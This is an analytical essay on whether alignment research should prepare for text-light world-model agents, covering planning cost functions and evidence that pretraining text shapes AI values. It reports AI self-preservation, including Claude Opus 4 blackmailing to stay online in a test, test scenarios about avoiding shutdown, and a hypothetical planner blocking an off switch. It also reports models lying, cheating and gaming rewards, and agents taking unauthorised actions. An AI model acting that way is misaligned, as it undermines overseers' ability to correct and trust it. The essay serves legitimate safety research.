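# Should alignment research prepare now for world-model agents trained on little text?

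## What a text-light world-model agent is, and the argument for preparing for one

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as writing a line of code, clicking on a web page or moving a robot's arm. Developers build most of today's leading agents on large language models, which are neural networks trained first on an enormous amount of human writing. Alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to act as people would want, has grown up around these agents. Researchers give them instructions in prose, read what they write while reasoning, and start from a model whose behaviour already resembles that of the people who wrote its training data. Some developers are instead pursuing agents that learn mainly from video and interaction and plan using a learned model of the world. Such an agent might become very capable without picking up the habits of decency that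 seem to come with text, and alignment researchers have to decide whether to work on a substitute for those habits before such an agent exists.

### Learning to predict and learning to act

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in text. It can write by outputting its own predictions, so pretraining is a form of imitative learning, in which a model learns to produce the behaviour it observed in its training data. Developers then train it further, in part by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a numerical reward. The reward can come from people's ratings, from a second model trained to predict those ratings, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests.

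Unlike text prediction, video prediction doesn't directly give an agent its actions. A network trained on videos of thousands of cooks may predict the frame in which a hand reaches for the salt, but that frame is not a motor command. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, bases much of his pessimism about future AI on this gap between prediction and action. Something other than prediction has to select the agent's actions, and it needs a standard for preferring one result to another.

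A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, usually given an action. The term is used loosely, and Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, count at least six kinds of research object called world models, including video predictors and generators of synthetic training data. An agent that plans needs a world model in the narrow sense, one that predicts what would happen if the agent took particular actions from its current situation. A model that is good at predicting how a typical kitchen video continues can still be poor at predicting what happens when somebody does something unusual in the kitchen.

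There are two main ways to build one. A generative world model predicts observations, such as the next frames of video. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a game in which the player has just turned left and the model generates the resulting view. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) hides parts of a video and trains the network to predict a representation of them. The aim is to capture predictable things, like the path of a moving object, and ignore details like the position of each blade of grass. The choice affects oversight because a person can watch a predicted video, but can't interpret a JEPA's prediction, which is a long list of numbers, until someone connects it to a further task.

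### One planning cycle

Yann LeCun, the machine-learning researcher most associated with this approach, set out the planning procedure in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He notes that control engineers have used the procedure's predecessor, model-predictive control, since the 1950s, and that the new part is learning the world model and the cost function.

An encoder turns the current observation, say a camera image, into a state z₀, which is a list of numbers. A search procedure proposes a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₕ₋₁, where h is the number of steps that the agent plans ahead. The world model f predicts the state after each action, and each prediction becomes the starting point for the next one:

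zₖ₊₁ = f(zₖ, aₖ)

A cost function C scores every predicted state, with lower scores preferred, and the planner adds up the scores:

J = C(z₁) + C(z₂) + … + C(zₕ)

The agent compares many candidate action sequences and carries out the first action of the one that scores best. It then takes a new observation and plans again, which limits the harm from mistaken predictions about the distant future.

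Suppose a household robot has to carry a mug to a sink 4 metres away, past a small child playing on the floor. In one time step it can walk, which covers 1 metre, or rush, which covers 2 metres and frightens the child. The state holds two numbers: d, the distance left to the sink, and s, which is 1 if the last step frightened the child and 0 otherwise. The robot plans two steps ahead. Its cost function is C = d + w·s, where the designers choose the weight w.

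| Candidate sequence | Predicted d | Predicted s | Total cost if w = 0 | Total cost if w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rush, rush | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 8 |
| rush, walk | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 3 | 6 |
| walk, rush | 3, 1 | 0, 1 | 4 | 7 |
| walk, walk | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 5 | 5 |

With w = 0 the robot rushes and reaches the sink in two steps. With w = 3 it walks the whole way. The world model is the same in both cases and correctly predicts the child's fright. Only the cost function differs. A positive weight is not always enough to prevent rushing, since at w = 1.8 the lowest-cost sequence still starts with a rush, with a cost of 4.8 compared with 5 for walking.

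If the state leaves out s, no value of w can help, because C can score only what the encoder passes on. This could easily happen in a JEPA. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the encoder may drop information that is difficult to predict. A child's reaction is much harder to predict than the path of a mug. A survey, *World Models* (2026), describes JEPA training as learning which aspects of the future are "predictable and relevant", but nothing in the training objective ties relevance to what people care about.

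Working planners often use an image of the finished task instead of a hand-written cost. The operator supplies the image, the encoder turns it into a goal state, and C measures how far the predicted state is from that goal. The raw cost in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) averages the squared differences over 256 image patches with 1,280 numbers each, so a patch that shows a child's face gets the same weight as a patch of wall. The planner in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) includes only the last predicted step in the cost, so frightening someone would add nothing to the cost if it left no trace in the final scene. The planner in *Stuck in Place* (2026) sums over all the steps, but it puts about 51% of the weight on the last frame and about 3% on the frame that the robot reaches next.

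These planners also search far more widely than the robot with its four options. The one in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* samples 300 candidate sequences, keeps the best 30, and samples again around them. It does this 30 times, scoring 9,000 sequences for a single plan. Yu and colleagues note that planners tend to seek out the regions where a model is over-optimistic. Planners can exploit a gap in the cost function in the same way, because a search for the lowest score is quite likely to find a gap that an agent acting at random might seldom reach.

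### Five places where text can enter

Hardly any agent is free of human text, so the definition of "text-light" has to specify which text counts. Text enters most obviously through pretraining data, but developers may also train a video model on captioned clips or condition it on a text instruction as well as an action.

Text can also supply an agent's goals and reward. A person or a language model may write the goal, or the reward may come from a model built from a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open-weight reward models and found that their value biases depended on the underlying language model. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words related to agency, and those built on Google's Gemma favoured words related to communion, even when the rating data and fine-tuning procedure were identical.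 An agent that had never read any text could therefore still take on values from text if developers trained it against such a reward model.

The remaining entry points are deliberation, where the agent works out in words what to do, and human supervision, where people write rules, corrections and assessments.

A text-light world-model agent is an agent that chooses actions by predicting their results in a world model, and for which human text is neither the main training data, nor the source of its goals, nor the medium in which it deliberates. Captions on its training videos do not disqualify it, and neither does written supervision, unless developers turn the written feedback into the agent's reward. An agent that takes typed commands still qualifies if a command like "bring the mug" only picks out a target state and the rest of the cost function C comes from elsewhere. It does not qualify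 if a language model expands the command into a full cost function, including unstated requirements such as not frightening children, because text is then the source of its goals.

A text-light agent differs from a language-model agent in how it uses its world model and where its data and goals come from. Having a world model does not set it apart, because a competent language-model agent should have one too. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that if an agent pursues sequences of sub-goals with a success rate within some bound of the best possible, its choices can be used to reconstruct an approximate model of how its environment responds to actions. The approximation improves as the agent fails less often and manages longer sequences. The proof assumes a finite, fully observable environment whose rules do not change, and it does not cover agents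 that care only about the immediate next step. Within those limits, it holds whatever the agent's architecture or training.

Four types of system test the definition.

| Type of system | Main training data | Source of goals | How it chooses actions | Text-light? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-playing planner | Its own games | A score for winning, written in code | Search in a learned model of the game | Yes |
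| Video-pretrained robot planner | Video, plus some robot recordings | A picture of the finished task | Search in a learned model of the scene | Yes |
| Robot policy built on a vision-language model | Text and captioned images, then robot demonstrations | Instructions in words | Directly from image and instruction | No |
| Video simulator steered by a language model | Video for the simulator, text for the language model | Instructions in words | The language model proposes and judges | No |

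The game-playing planner meets every criterion, but nobody needs to prepare for it, because it acts only on a board and a score for winning captures nearly everything its designers want. The case for preparation concerns agents that have the same structure but can act in many ways among people.

The video-pretrained robot planner is closer to that, though still a long way off. Assran and colleagues trained such a system and had robot arms in two laboratories reach for, grasp and move objects. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) describes the process as "purely vision-based", but people guided much of it. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures besides the final one, showing the object in the gripper and then near its destination, and fixed in advance how many time steps the planner would spend on each. If a language model chose the pictures instead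 of a person, the system would no longer be text-light.

The robot policy built on a vision-language model is not a text-light world-model agent, because most of its training came from text and captioned images and because it does not choose actions by predicting their results. The steered simulator is a language-anchored hybrid, meaning a system that predicts or acts with a world model while a language model sets, interprets or checks its goals. Its simulator may have been trained on little text, but the component that determines what counts as success was trained on a great deal.

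LeCun's design also lets an agent train a fast reactive policy to copy its planner's choices. The policy then acts without predicting anything. Such an agent still belongs with the text-light ones, because C was the standard that shaped its habits.

### Knowing what people value, and being moved by it

A text-light agent may lack a value prior, the leaning towards humanly acceptable behaviour that a model gets from pretraining, before anyone trains it to behave well. Experiments can detect and shift such leanings in language models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on varying amounts of writing about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and the effect persisted, though weaker, after later training.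 A non-linguistic value prior would be a similar leaning from another source, such as video, human ratings or a designed reward.

An agent trained on millions of hours of video would very likely learn a great deal about people, including what hurts and pleases them. But a planning agent holds this knowledge in its encoder and world model, and whether that knowledge affects its choices depends on its cost function, which better predictions don't change. The robot with w = 0, for example, predicted the child's fright accurately and rushed anyway.

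Byrnes gives the example of Ahmed, a man queuing for ice cream. An observer without social instincts would learn what Ahmed wants and how queues work, but would join the queue only if it already wanted ice cream. Most people would also feel some pull to fit in, or some sympathy if Ahmed looked sad. Byrnes holds that these reactions come from innate drives, and that a planning agent would lack those drives unless somebody built them in.

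Psychopaths are a possible human parallel. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) make this claim in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. The comparison is a useful illustration but weaker evidence, because the Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)* calls the findings on whether psychopaths judge moral questions correctly "quite mixed". The argument about planning agents doesn't depend on this comparison, since it follows from how the cycle works.

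Knowledge of people is still useful. A designer who wants the robot to avoid frightening children needs a model state that represents fright, and good video training might provide one. But the designer would then have to find the right feature and give it enough weight across all the situations the robot might face.

### The argument in four premises

The case for preparing now runs as follows.

1. **Likelihood.** Text-light world-model agents have a large enough chance of becoming powerful and widely used, soon enough for today's research to bear on them.
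2. **Loss.** Such agents would lack a value prior that human text now supplies, and their ordinary training would not replace it.
3. **Tractability.** Researchers can do useful work on the problem today, before the agents exist in mature form.
4. **Comparative worth.** That work is a better use of people and money than more work on language-model agents, work on hybrids, or the same work done later.

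All four are matters of degree, and a funder who doubts one of them does not always end up at zero.

Someone who rejects the likelihood premise outright should fund little more than one or two people to track whether text-light agents are gaining ground. But Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, argues that one of two things will happen. Either language models keep drawing their abilities from imitation and some other kind of AI eventually overtakes them, or developers push them past human data by making them pursue outcomes, and the influence of pretraining fades. On that view, research into motives that do not come from text remains valuable even if text-light agents never arrive. A commenter on the essay objects that a model that starts from imitation might keep human-like goals as it gets better at pursuing them.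 If the commenter is right, doubts about likelihood justify a much deeper budget cut.

Rejecting the loss premise changes which research should be funded. If video of people, or the ratings and rewards that developers would use anyway, gave these agents as good a start as text gives language models, there would be no missing prior to replace. The open problem would be how well alignment findings and tools made for language models transfer to another kind of system. A sensible programme would test whether existing monitors and evaluations work on an agent whose plans are sequences of vectors.

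A funder who accepts the claims about both likelihood and loss but thinks the work is premature should keep most of the money in reserve. A cost function designed for today's tabletop robot planners may fit the eventual agents badly, and the most important details, such as which information the encoder keeps, are still changing from paper to paper. Some spending would still make sense, on forecasts and on agreements that give outside researchers early access to new systems.

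The comparative premise is the hardest to establish, because even if the other three are true, the money might be better spent elsewhere. Language-model agents are already in use and causing trouble, and a hybrid agent controlled by its language model might not need a separate source of values. Without this premise, there is no case for a dedicated programme, however dangerous text-light agents may be. The best reply is that if very few people work on values for text-light agents, the first handful of researchers could learn more than the same number would add to the much larger field of language-model alignment. That would justify a small research effort but not moving the whole field.

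## What human text gives an agent's values, and what would be lost without it

The loss premise is that an agent trained on little text would start without the tendency to behave decently that language models get from pretraining. Whether this is true depends on how language models acquire that tendency and how long they keep it.

### From watching people to acting like them

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that when an AI system does something skilful, such as writing a correct proof, there must be an explanation other than luck, because random output would almost never be a proof. For a current language model, his explanation is that a person would write the same thing in similar circumstances. For an agent that learns from reward and plans ahead, his explanation is that the output is part of a plan the agent wants to carry out, and that it wants this because of its present and past rewards.

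Byrnes puts each explanation at 99% and gives a partly invented example. A model has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ of writing a certain difficult proof before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One way to compare the stages is to count the doublings in probability. Pretraining contributes about 156 and the two later stages together about 8, so pretraining accounts for roughly 95% of the total. Byrnes admits that the figures are guesses. Counting doublings also makes the rise from 1% to 30% look trivial, although it makes a useless tool useful to a user.

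A language model both observes and produces text, and it writes by outputting its own predictions, so what it learns to predict directly becomes what it does. In people, hearing a sentence and saying it involve different signals, and a person who copies someone does so out of some motive. In Byrnes's example, you might take up skateboarding if someone you admire does it and avoid it if someone you despise does. A pretrained language model copies human behaviour without needing a motive, and it tends to pick up the habits and attitudes behind that behaviour.

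An agent that predicts video and acts on reward separates seeing from doing, as humans do, but it doesn't necessarily have human motives. From Ahmed in the ice-cream queue, such an agent learns only facts, which in Byrnes's terms are "is" and not "ought". This includes what it learns about Ahmed's mind, since hunters and soldiers can also work out what their targets are thinking without adopting their goals.

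The agent will still queue if queuing is the easiest way to get what its cost function favours, and it will look polite to an onlooker. But Byrnes thinks people wrongly assume that an agent that benefits from following norms 95% of the time will also follow them the other 5% of the time. Good behaviour in ordinary conditions would therefore be weak evidence that a planner will behave well in other conditions, although it is reasonable evidence that a person will.

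Byrnes thinks kind behaviour is reasonable evidence of lasting kindness in a language model, at least one with little reinforcement learning. People who act kindly in internet text are mostly not preparing a betrayal, so a model that copies them mostly copies lasting kindness. Training on ratings then removes rude and incoherent answers. Raters can't distinguish lasting kindness from feigned kindness, so both become more common, but their proportion stays as pretraining set it. A planner trained from scratch doesn't start with that favourable proportion.

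That is why he does not expect ratings to fill the gap. In a language model, training on ratings selects among patterns that already exist, often under a penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained state, but in a text-light agent it would have to build the whole pattern of behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose views the essay criticises, replies in the comments that training on ratings, interpretability and control (methods for limiting what an untrustworthy system can do) all look transferable. He also expects developers who move towards planning agents to use language models as a component. He agrees that the two kinds of system can differ a great deal for alignment, so they disagree about how much these methods would work without the prior from human text.

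Byrnes's claims about imitation and his claims about planning and reward have different support. On imitation, Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that a very advanced learner trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and argue that each one fails. Their conclusion concerns supervised learning, so it doesn't carry over to a model after heavy reinforcement learning. On planning and reward, Byrnes relies on theory and on the record of older agents, such as a program that paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. The Tetris example shows that such agents don't pick up unstated intentions, which is enough to support the premise that something would be lost without human text. Because the program had a crude reward and a tiny environment, it is much weaker evidence for Byrnes's further claim that a powerful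 agent of this kind would scheme against people.

### Habits, concepts and a way to be told

Human text gives an agent habits of behaviour, concepts such as promise or consent, and a way for people to tell it what they want. An agent trained on little text would lose some of these more than others.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI developer Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many different characters during pretraining, and that post-training (everything developers do to the model after pretraining) draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, developers who reward a few thousand helpful answers also get the other habits of a helpful character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds that pretraining covers a far broader range of contexts than post-training, so habits learned from text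 can apply in situations that no developer thought to include.

These habits are what an agent trained on little text would most clearly lack. No matter how accurately its world model simulated a kind nurse, the agent would have no tendency to act like her.

An agent trained on little text would still learn some human concepts. Fear, pain and effort have visible signs, and representing them helps a model predict video. Consent often has no visible sign. Two clips of a man wheeling a bicycle out of a shed can match frame for frame, even if the owner has lent it to him in only one of them. The difference lies in an earlier conversation, and it may become visible only when the owner gets home, if at all. A video model would learn the distinction only as far as it helped with prediction. Promises would be harder still to learn, because the model would have to connect words spoken on Monday with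 what somebody is entitled to expect on Friday.

Text spells out ideas such as consent and permission. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) describes language models as absorbing a record of human social interaction that includes laws, contracts and negotiations, and people write contracts largely to settle who may do what. Video with sound would carry some of this, but an agent that learned about consent mainly from recorded speech would still be relying on language. Text also gives the concept a name, so a researcher can study how a language model treats consent by asking it, or by looking at what happens inside the model when the word appears. A planner trained on little text might hold a rough equivalent somewhere among thousands of unlabelled numbers, where it would be harder to find.

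Tice and colleagues gave Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model a large set of questions, each offering one acceptable action and one that suits a misaligned AI system. With instructions only on how to answer, the model picked the misaligned action 44% of the time. Adding a nine-word sentence that described it as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant reduced the rate to 19%. The sentence can have this effect only because the model has already learned from human text what those words imply in thousands of situations.

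Developers also use text to shape a model's values during training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) compares the usual instruction-and-answer examples with documents in the style of pretraining data, and presents evidence that the documents are especially effective for robust alignment. Anthropic had a similar experience when it tried to stop its Claude models from resorting to blackmail in tests. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, demonstrations of good behaviour weren't enough, and the company got its best results by teaching the model why the bad behaviour was wrong. A system that lacked the concepts in such an explanation couldn't use it.

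A text-light agent could still accept commands, but it would miss what people leave unsaid, and the developer would have to put that into code or a learned score. Byrnes calls this the problem of the literal genie, and thinks researchers dismissed it too quickly once language models turned out to understand ordinary requests. Of the three things, the channel is probably the easiest to restore, since a developer can attach a language model to interpret what people say, which would make the agent a language-anchored hybrid.

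### An experiment on the pretraining text

The study by Tice and colleagues is the most direct evidence that pretraining content shapes how a model later behaves. They trained models from scratch on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, a stage called midtraining. They varied only the material about AI between models.

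The Unfiltered model was trained on unmodified web text. For the Filtered model, the team used a blocklist to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters negatively, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated other documents to replace them. Two more models were trained on the unfiltered web text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems taking the harmful option in high-stakes decisions, and the other's showed them considering that option and declining it. Other language models wrote the nearly 15 million synthetic documents as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film summaries.

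The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action was always one that would help a system with almost any bad goal, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the 2,671 scenarios drawn from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect spreads beyond the situations in the training data.

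All four models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the share of questions on which each model picked the misaligned action.

| Model | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training | Article questions, after post-training, with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" sentence |
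|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Added documents on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Added documents on aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The effect also persisted after post-training, which brought the Unfiltered model down only to 35%. That comparison overstates the documents' advantage, because the safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with misuse and toxic content, while the test covered deception and power-seeking. The team thinks this mismatch also explains why the best model got slightly worse during post-training, from 9% to 13%.

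Timing mattered less than one might expect. When the team added the aligned documents only in the last 1% or so of training, the rate was 1% before post-training and 15% after it. A developer could therefore apply the method to a model that already exists. The method lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points.

The effect was also fairly narrow. The team tried two sets of stories with virtuous AI characters, including public-domain novels rewritten to add a steadfast AI companion, and both did much worse than the targeted documents. The stories may have spent too many words on plot and scenery, or the targeted documents may have succeeded because they closely resembled the test. The models barely differed on a general personality questionnaire. In a further experiment, aligned documents did not help prevent a model from becoming broadly misaligned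 after training on narrowly harmful data.

The loss premise should be judged against a random baseline of 50%, since each question has two options. The Unfiltered model's 45% and 40% are not much better than that, so the web as it stands gave these small models only a slight lean in the right direction. The Filtered model's 31% and 22% are a better guide to what human writing contributes when little of it concerns AI. That lean is real but modest, and most of the improvement to single figures came from documents designed for the purpose.

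Even the study's Filtered model trained on some 450 billion tokens of human text, so the experiment cannot show how a system trained on almost none would behave. The questions are also in words, so a planner that searches over video predictions couldn't take the test. An equivalent test would place a planner and a language-model agent in the same physical situations and count the harmful choices each made, though the planner's result would depend heavily on the cost function the experimenters gave it.

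Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits even as evidence about language models. Their models were small, they trained each version only once, and their test questions didn't involve long tasks or tools. They also left out reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which leading developers now use heavily. Still, the study shows that changing about 1% of the pretraining text can shift a small model's choices by more than 30 points, and that much of the shift survives ordinary post-training. This supports the claim that text supplies a value prior, but suggests that the prior in unedited text is weaker than defenders of the premise might hope.

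### Text carries bad conduct too

Human writing contains plenty of threats, fraud and cruelty, and a model that copies people will copy some of it. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* argues that blackmail is a limiting case of the same relations that produce market prices, authority and ultimatums, and that language models generalise to it when one party has an extreme advantage in power or information. On this view, it is naive to expect a model to learn only the behaviour we approve of from text.

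The best-known example is Claude Opus 4, which resorted to blackmail to stay online in a theoretical test scenario. Researchers at Anthropic considered whether training in good behaviour had accidentally rewarded the blackmail, whether it had spread from another part of training, or whether safety training had left a gap in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that the company traces the behaviour to internet text, including science fiction, that portrays AI as evil and wanting to preserve itself.

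If that diagnosis is right, a text-light agent would at least be free of that script. But the diagnosis is evidence that a pretraining prior affects behavior in situations that later training missed, and under the loss premise, good habits from pretraining carry over in the same way. A planner can also act badly without a script. If its world model predicts that blocking a person's way to the off switch will let it finish a task, and its cost function counts only the task, the search can find that plan.

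The figures from Tice and colleagues also complicate the objection. The model trained with extra documents about misaligned AI ended post-training at 27%, better than the Unfiltered model's 35%. The team tentatively suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. I wouldn't rely on this much, because the result reversed when the same documents appeared only in the last 1% or so of training. In that case, the rate was 74% before post-training and 46% after it.

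The experiment shows fairly clearly that developers can edit this prior. Filtering out stories about AI helped, and adding good examples helped more. Nobody can do the same for a text-light agent by adding documents, so even a badly contaminated text prior has the advantage of being easy to edit.

### Reinforcement learning may wear the prior away

A more serious objection is that language-model agents may be losing the prior they get from human text. If they are, text-light agents would not be unusual in lacking it.

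Byrnes largely accepts this. In *Foom & Doom 2* he distinguishes the language models of about 2024 from later ones that developers trained on rewards that can be checked automatically. Such training selects for success by any available means, so he expects it to increase the share of behaviour that is good only until an opportunity to misbehave arises. As evidence, he cites heavy users who found that the newer reasoning models lie and cheat much more than their predecessors. He also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted using training environments in which a model could succeed by cheating.

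He describes the trade as an exchange rate, the amount of trustworthiness lost for each gain in competence. Better environments should lower the rate, but he doesn't know whether it can reach zero. Several developers disclosed in 2026 that their language-model agents had taken actions nobody authorised. These disclosures show that a text prior doesn't guarantee good conduct, but not that reinforcement learning weakened the prior.

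There is some evidence on the other side. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found that post-training largely preserved the main structure of the layer that converts a language model's internal state into words. The paper also cites a finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning changes only 5–30% of a model's parameters. Byrnes himself argues that training on verifiable rewards uses a lot of computation but makes relatively few changes to the model.

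This evidence is less reassuring than it looks. Changing a small share of a model's parameters can change its behaviour a great deal if they are the right ones. The structure that persisted in the word layer also included clusters of problematic vocabulary, so its persistence doesn't show that the model will behave well. And Tice and colleagues did no reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, so their finding that the prior lasts doesn't cover the training that worries Byrnes.

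Marks and colleagues leave open whether models will keep behaving like characters from text as reinforcement learning grows. A reader commenting on *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong points to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which training for agency has a significant effect once it uses more computation than pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* starts from the same concern, that later training can erode good behaviour, and tests whether a desired character lasts longer if models see examples of it early. Its models have 3 billion parameters and are trained on 500 billion tokens. They see the examples from the very first token, at the midtraining stage, at both points, or never, and then all get identical post-training.

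Byrnes also gives a long-run version of the argument in the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and supposes that they come out having invented new sciences. Some mechanism must have selected which new ideas to keep. If it kept whatever seemed right to the models, he expects that errors would pile up until progress stopped. If it kept whatever worked, the influence of pretraining would fade over the centuries. A commenter replies that people also learn by finding out what works, without becoming ruthless, and that a model might imitate this process along with the rest of human behaviour. Byrnes thinks that models imitate what a person knows at a given moment much better than they imitate how that person learns something new, but neither he nor the commenter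 has an experiment to settle the question.

For a funder, the relevant loss is the difference between a text-light agent and the language-model agents of the same period. If Byrnes is right about erosion, that difference is shrinking, and a comparison with the language models of 2024 would overstate the case for a programme. The need for a source of good motives other than text would be greater, but it would apply to both kinds of agent. The erosion makes little practical difference to Byrnes, who expects a new kind of AI to overtake language models anyway, but it should matter a great deal to anyone who expects language models to stay ahead.

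### People also behave well on video

Cameras record people queuing, sharing food and comforting each other. If a language model can learn decency from text that nobody wrote for that purpose, a video model can probably learn some from millions of hours of such footage.

Byrnes replies that video and actions are in different formats. He mentions an exercise in which Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt show a single frame from a film and ask what actions are being performed, a question with no obvious answer. Developers could try to get around this by training one network to infer the movements behind each clip and a second to produce those movements in similar scenes. The second network would be an imitative learner, so Byrnes's reasons for trusting copied kindness would apply to it roughly as well as they do to a language model. Video could therefore pass on values, depending on how developers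 use it.

In a text-light world-model agent, a policy that imitates people could propose actions, but the cost function would still determine which one is chosen. Suppose a robot has to carry a mug past a child, and one person in a thousand would push the child aside. A robot that copied people would push the child about once in a thousand trips. A planner that drew 300 proposals from the same policy would have a 26% chance of drawing at least one push, and with 3,000 proposals the chance would be 95%. If pushing saves time and the cost function doesn't account for the child, the planner picks a push whenever one is drawn. With 3,000 proposals, the robot would therefore push the child on about 95% of trips, even though the policy accurately models what people do.

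Designers could counter this by drawing fewer proposals, or by penalizing actions that people seldom take, much as training on ratings penalizes a language model for moving far from its pretrained state. Either change would carry some human habits from video into the planner, and would count as a non-linguistic value prior. Both would also rule out good plans that are unusual. Byrnes thinks such restraint does little harm to a language model's abilities, because they come from pretraining, but would stop an agent whose abilities come from reward and planning from becoming capable at all.

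## How much text goes into the agents and world models of 2024–2026

Agents that learn mainly from video and choose actions by predicting the results exist only in early forms. The closest examples are V-JEPA 2-AC, a robot planner from Meta, and Dreamer 4, a Minecraft-playing agent from Google DeepMind, and each does a small range of tasks. The agents that handle many kinds of tasks, and the simulators that generate almost any scene, rely on human language, often through a language model that gives instructions or checks results.

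### World models that plan and world models that train

An agent can use a world model while it acts or only while it learns. V-JEPA 2-AC uses its world model to plan as it acts, and it has no other way to choose actions. Before each movement, the software searches for actions that would bring the robot closer to a goal image, considering 800 candidates in each of ten rounds.

Dreamer 4 trains its agent by reinforcement learning inside the predictions of its world model. When the agent plays the real game, it reacts to what is on the screen and doesn't search ahead. It still counts as a text-light world-model agent, as would an agent that runs on the reactive policy in LeCun's design.

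Robot developers use world models in other ways too. *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether generated robot videos obey physics, mentions two examples. GR00T N1's developers used a world model to produce training data, and π0.7 predicts future frames to guide its decisions. Yu and colleagues argue each use needs its own evidence. A model for planning has to respond correctly to different actions over a long stretch, while a model for training also has to be free of errors that an agent could learn to exploit.

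This difference affects how engineers can change an agent's values. If they rewrite a planner's cost function, its behaviour changes at the next step, because the search uses that function every time. An agent that learned in a training ground would have to be trained again, because its old reward has already shaped its behaviour.

The amount of text used in a simulator is also a poor guide to the amount used in the agents trained there. Genie 3, Google DeepMind's 2025 simulator, generates a scene from a written description and lets a user or an agent move through it. The simulator receives no information about the agent's goal and only responds to its actions (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). The same simulated street could therefore be used to train a language-model agent or an agent that has seen no text.

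An agent can still learn something false about people from a simulated environment. If simulated pedestrians carry on as before when an agent barges into them, the agent learns that barging has no consequences. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list interactions between several independent agents as an unsolved problem. Google DeepMind's page for *Genie 4*, the successor it announced in October 2026, lists the same problem.

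### Video, captions and actions in the training data

Meta pretrained V-JEPA 2, which has up to 1 billion parameters, on more than 1 million hours of internet video and 1 million still images, without captions. About a third of the training samples came from tutorial videos, which often show people working with their hands. Assran and colleagues then froze the network and trained a second one, with 300 million parameters, to predict the effect of a robot arm's movements. They trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering an arm by remote control. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for the task or its outcome.

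Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft, which paid players recorded along with their mouse and keyboard actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) tested how many of those actions the model needed. With actions for only 100 of the hours, it got 85% of the benefit of having them all on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. It could also predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game that it had seen only in videos without action data, with 76–80% of the benefit. Most internet video has no record of actions, so the result is encouraging for developers who want to train agents on it.

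SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for three-dimensional games, started with far more text because it is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a language model. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes further training on a mixture of gameplay and Gemini's pretraining data. In some of the gameplay, one person gave instructions while another played. A larger Gemini model wrote reasoning and dialogue for a small set of the recordings. The paper's description of the data omits the hours of gameplay and the proportions of the mixture.

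Neither the Genie 3 announcement nor the Genie 4 product page gives the hours of video or the number of captions used in training. The Genie 4 page says that another model, Gemini Omni, anchors the simulation in how the real world looks and behaves. It doesn't explain whether Genie 4 trained on Omni's output, shares part of its network or queries it while running, and the amount of text involved would differ greatly among these. Google DeepMind's researchers gave exact hours for Dreamer 4, so the lack of detail seems to have more to do with Genie being a product than with the company's general practice.

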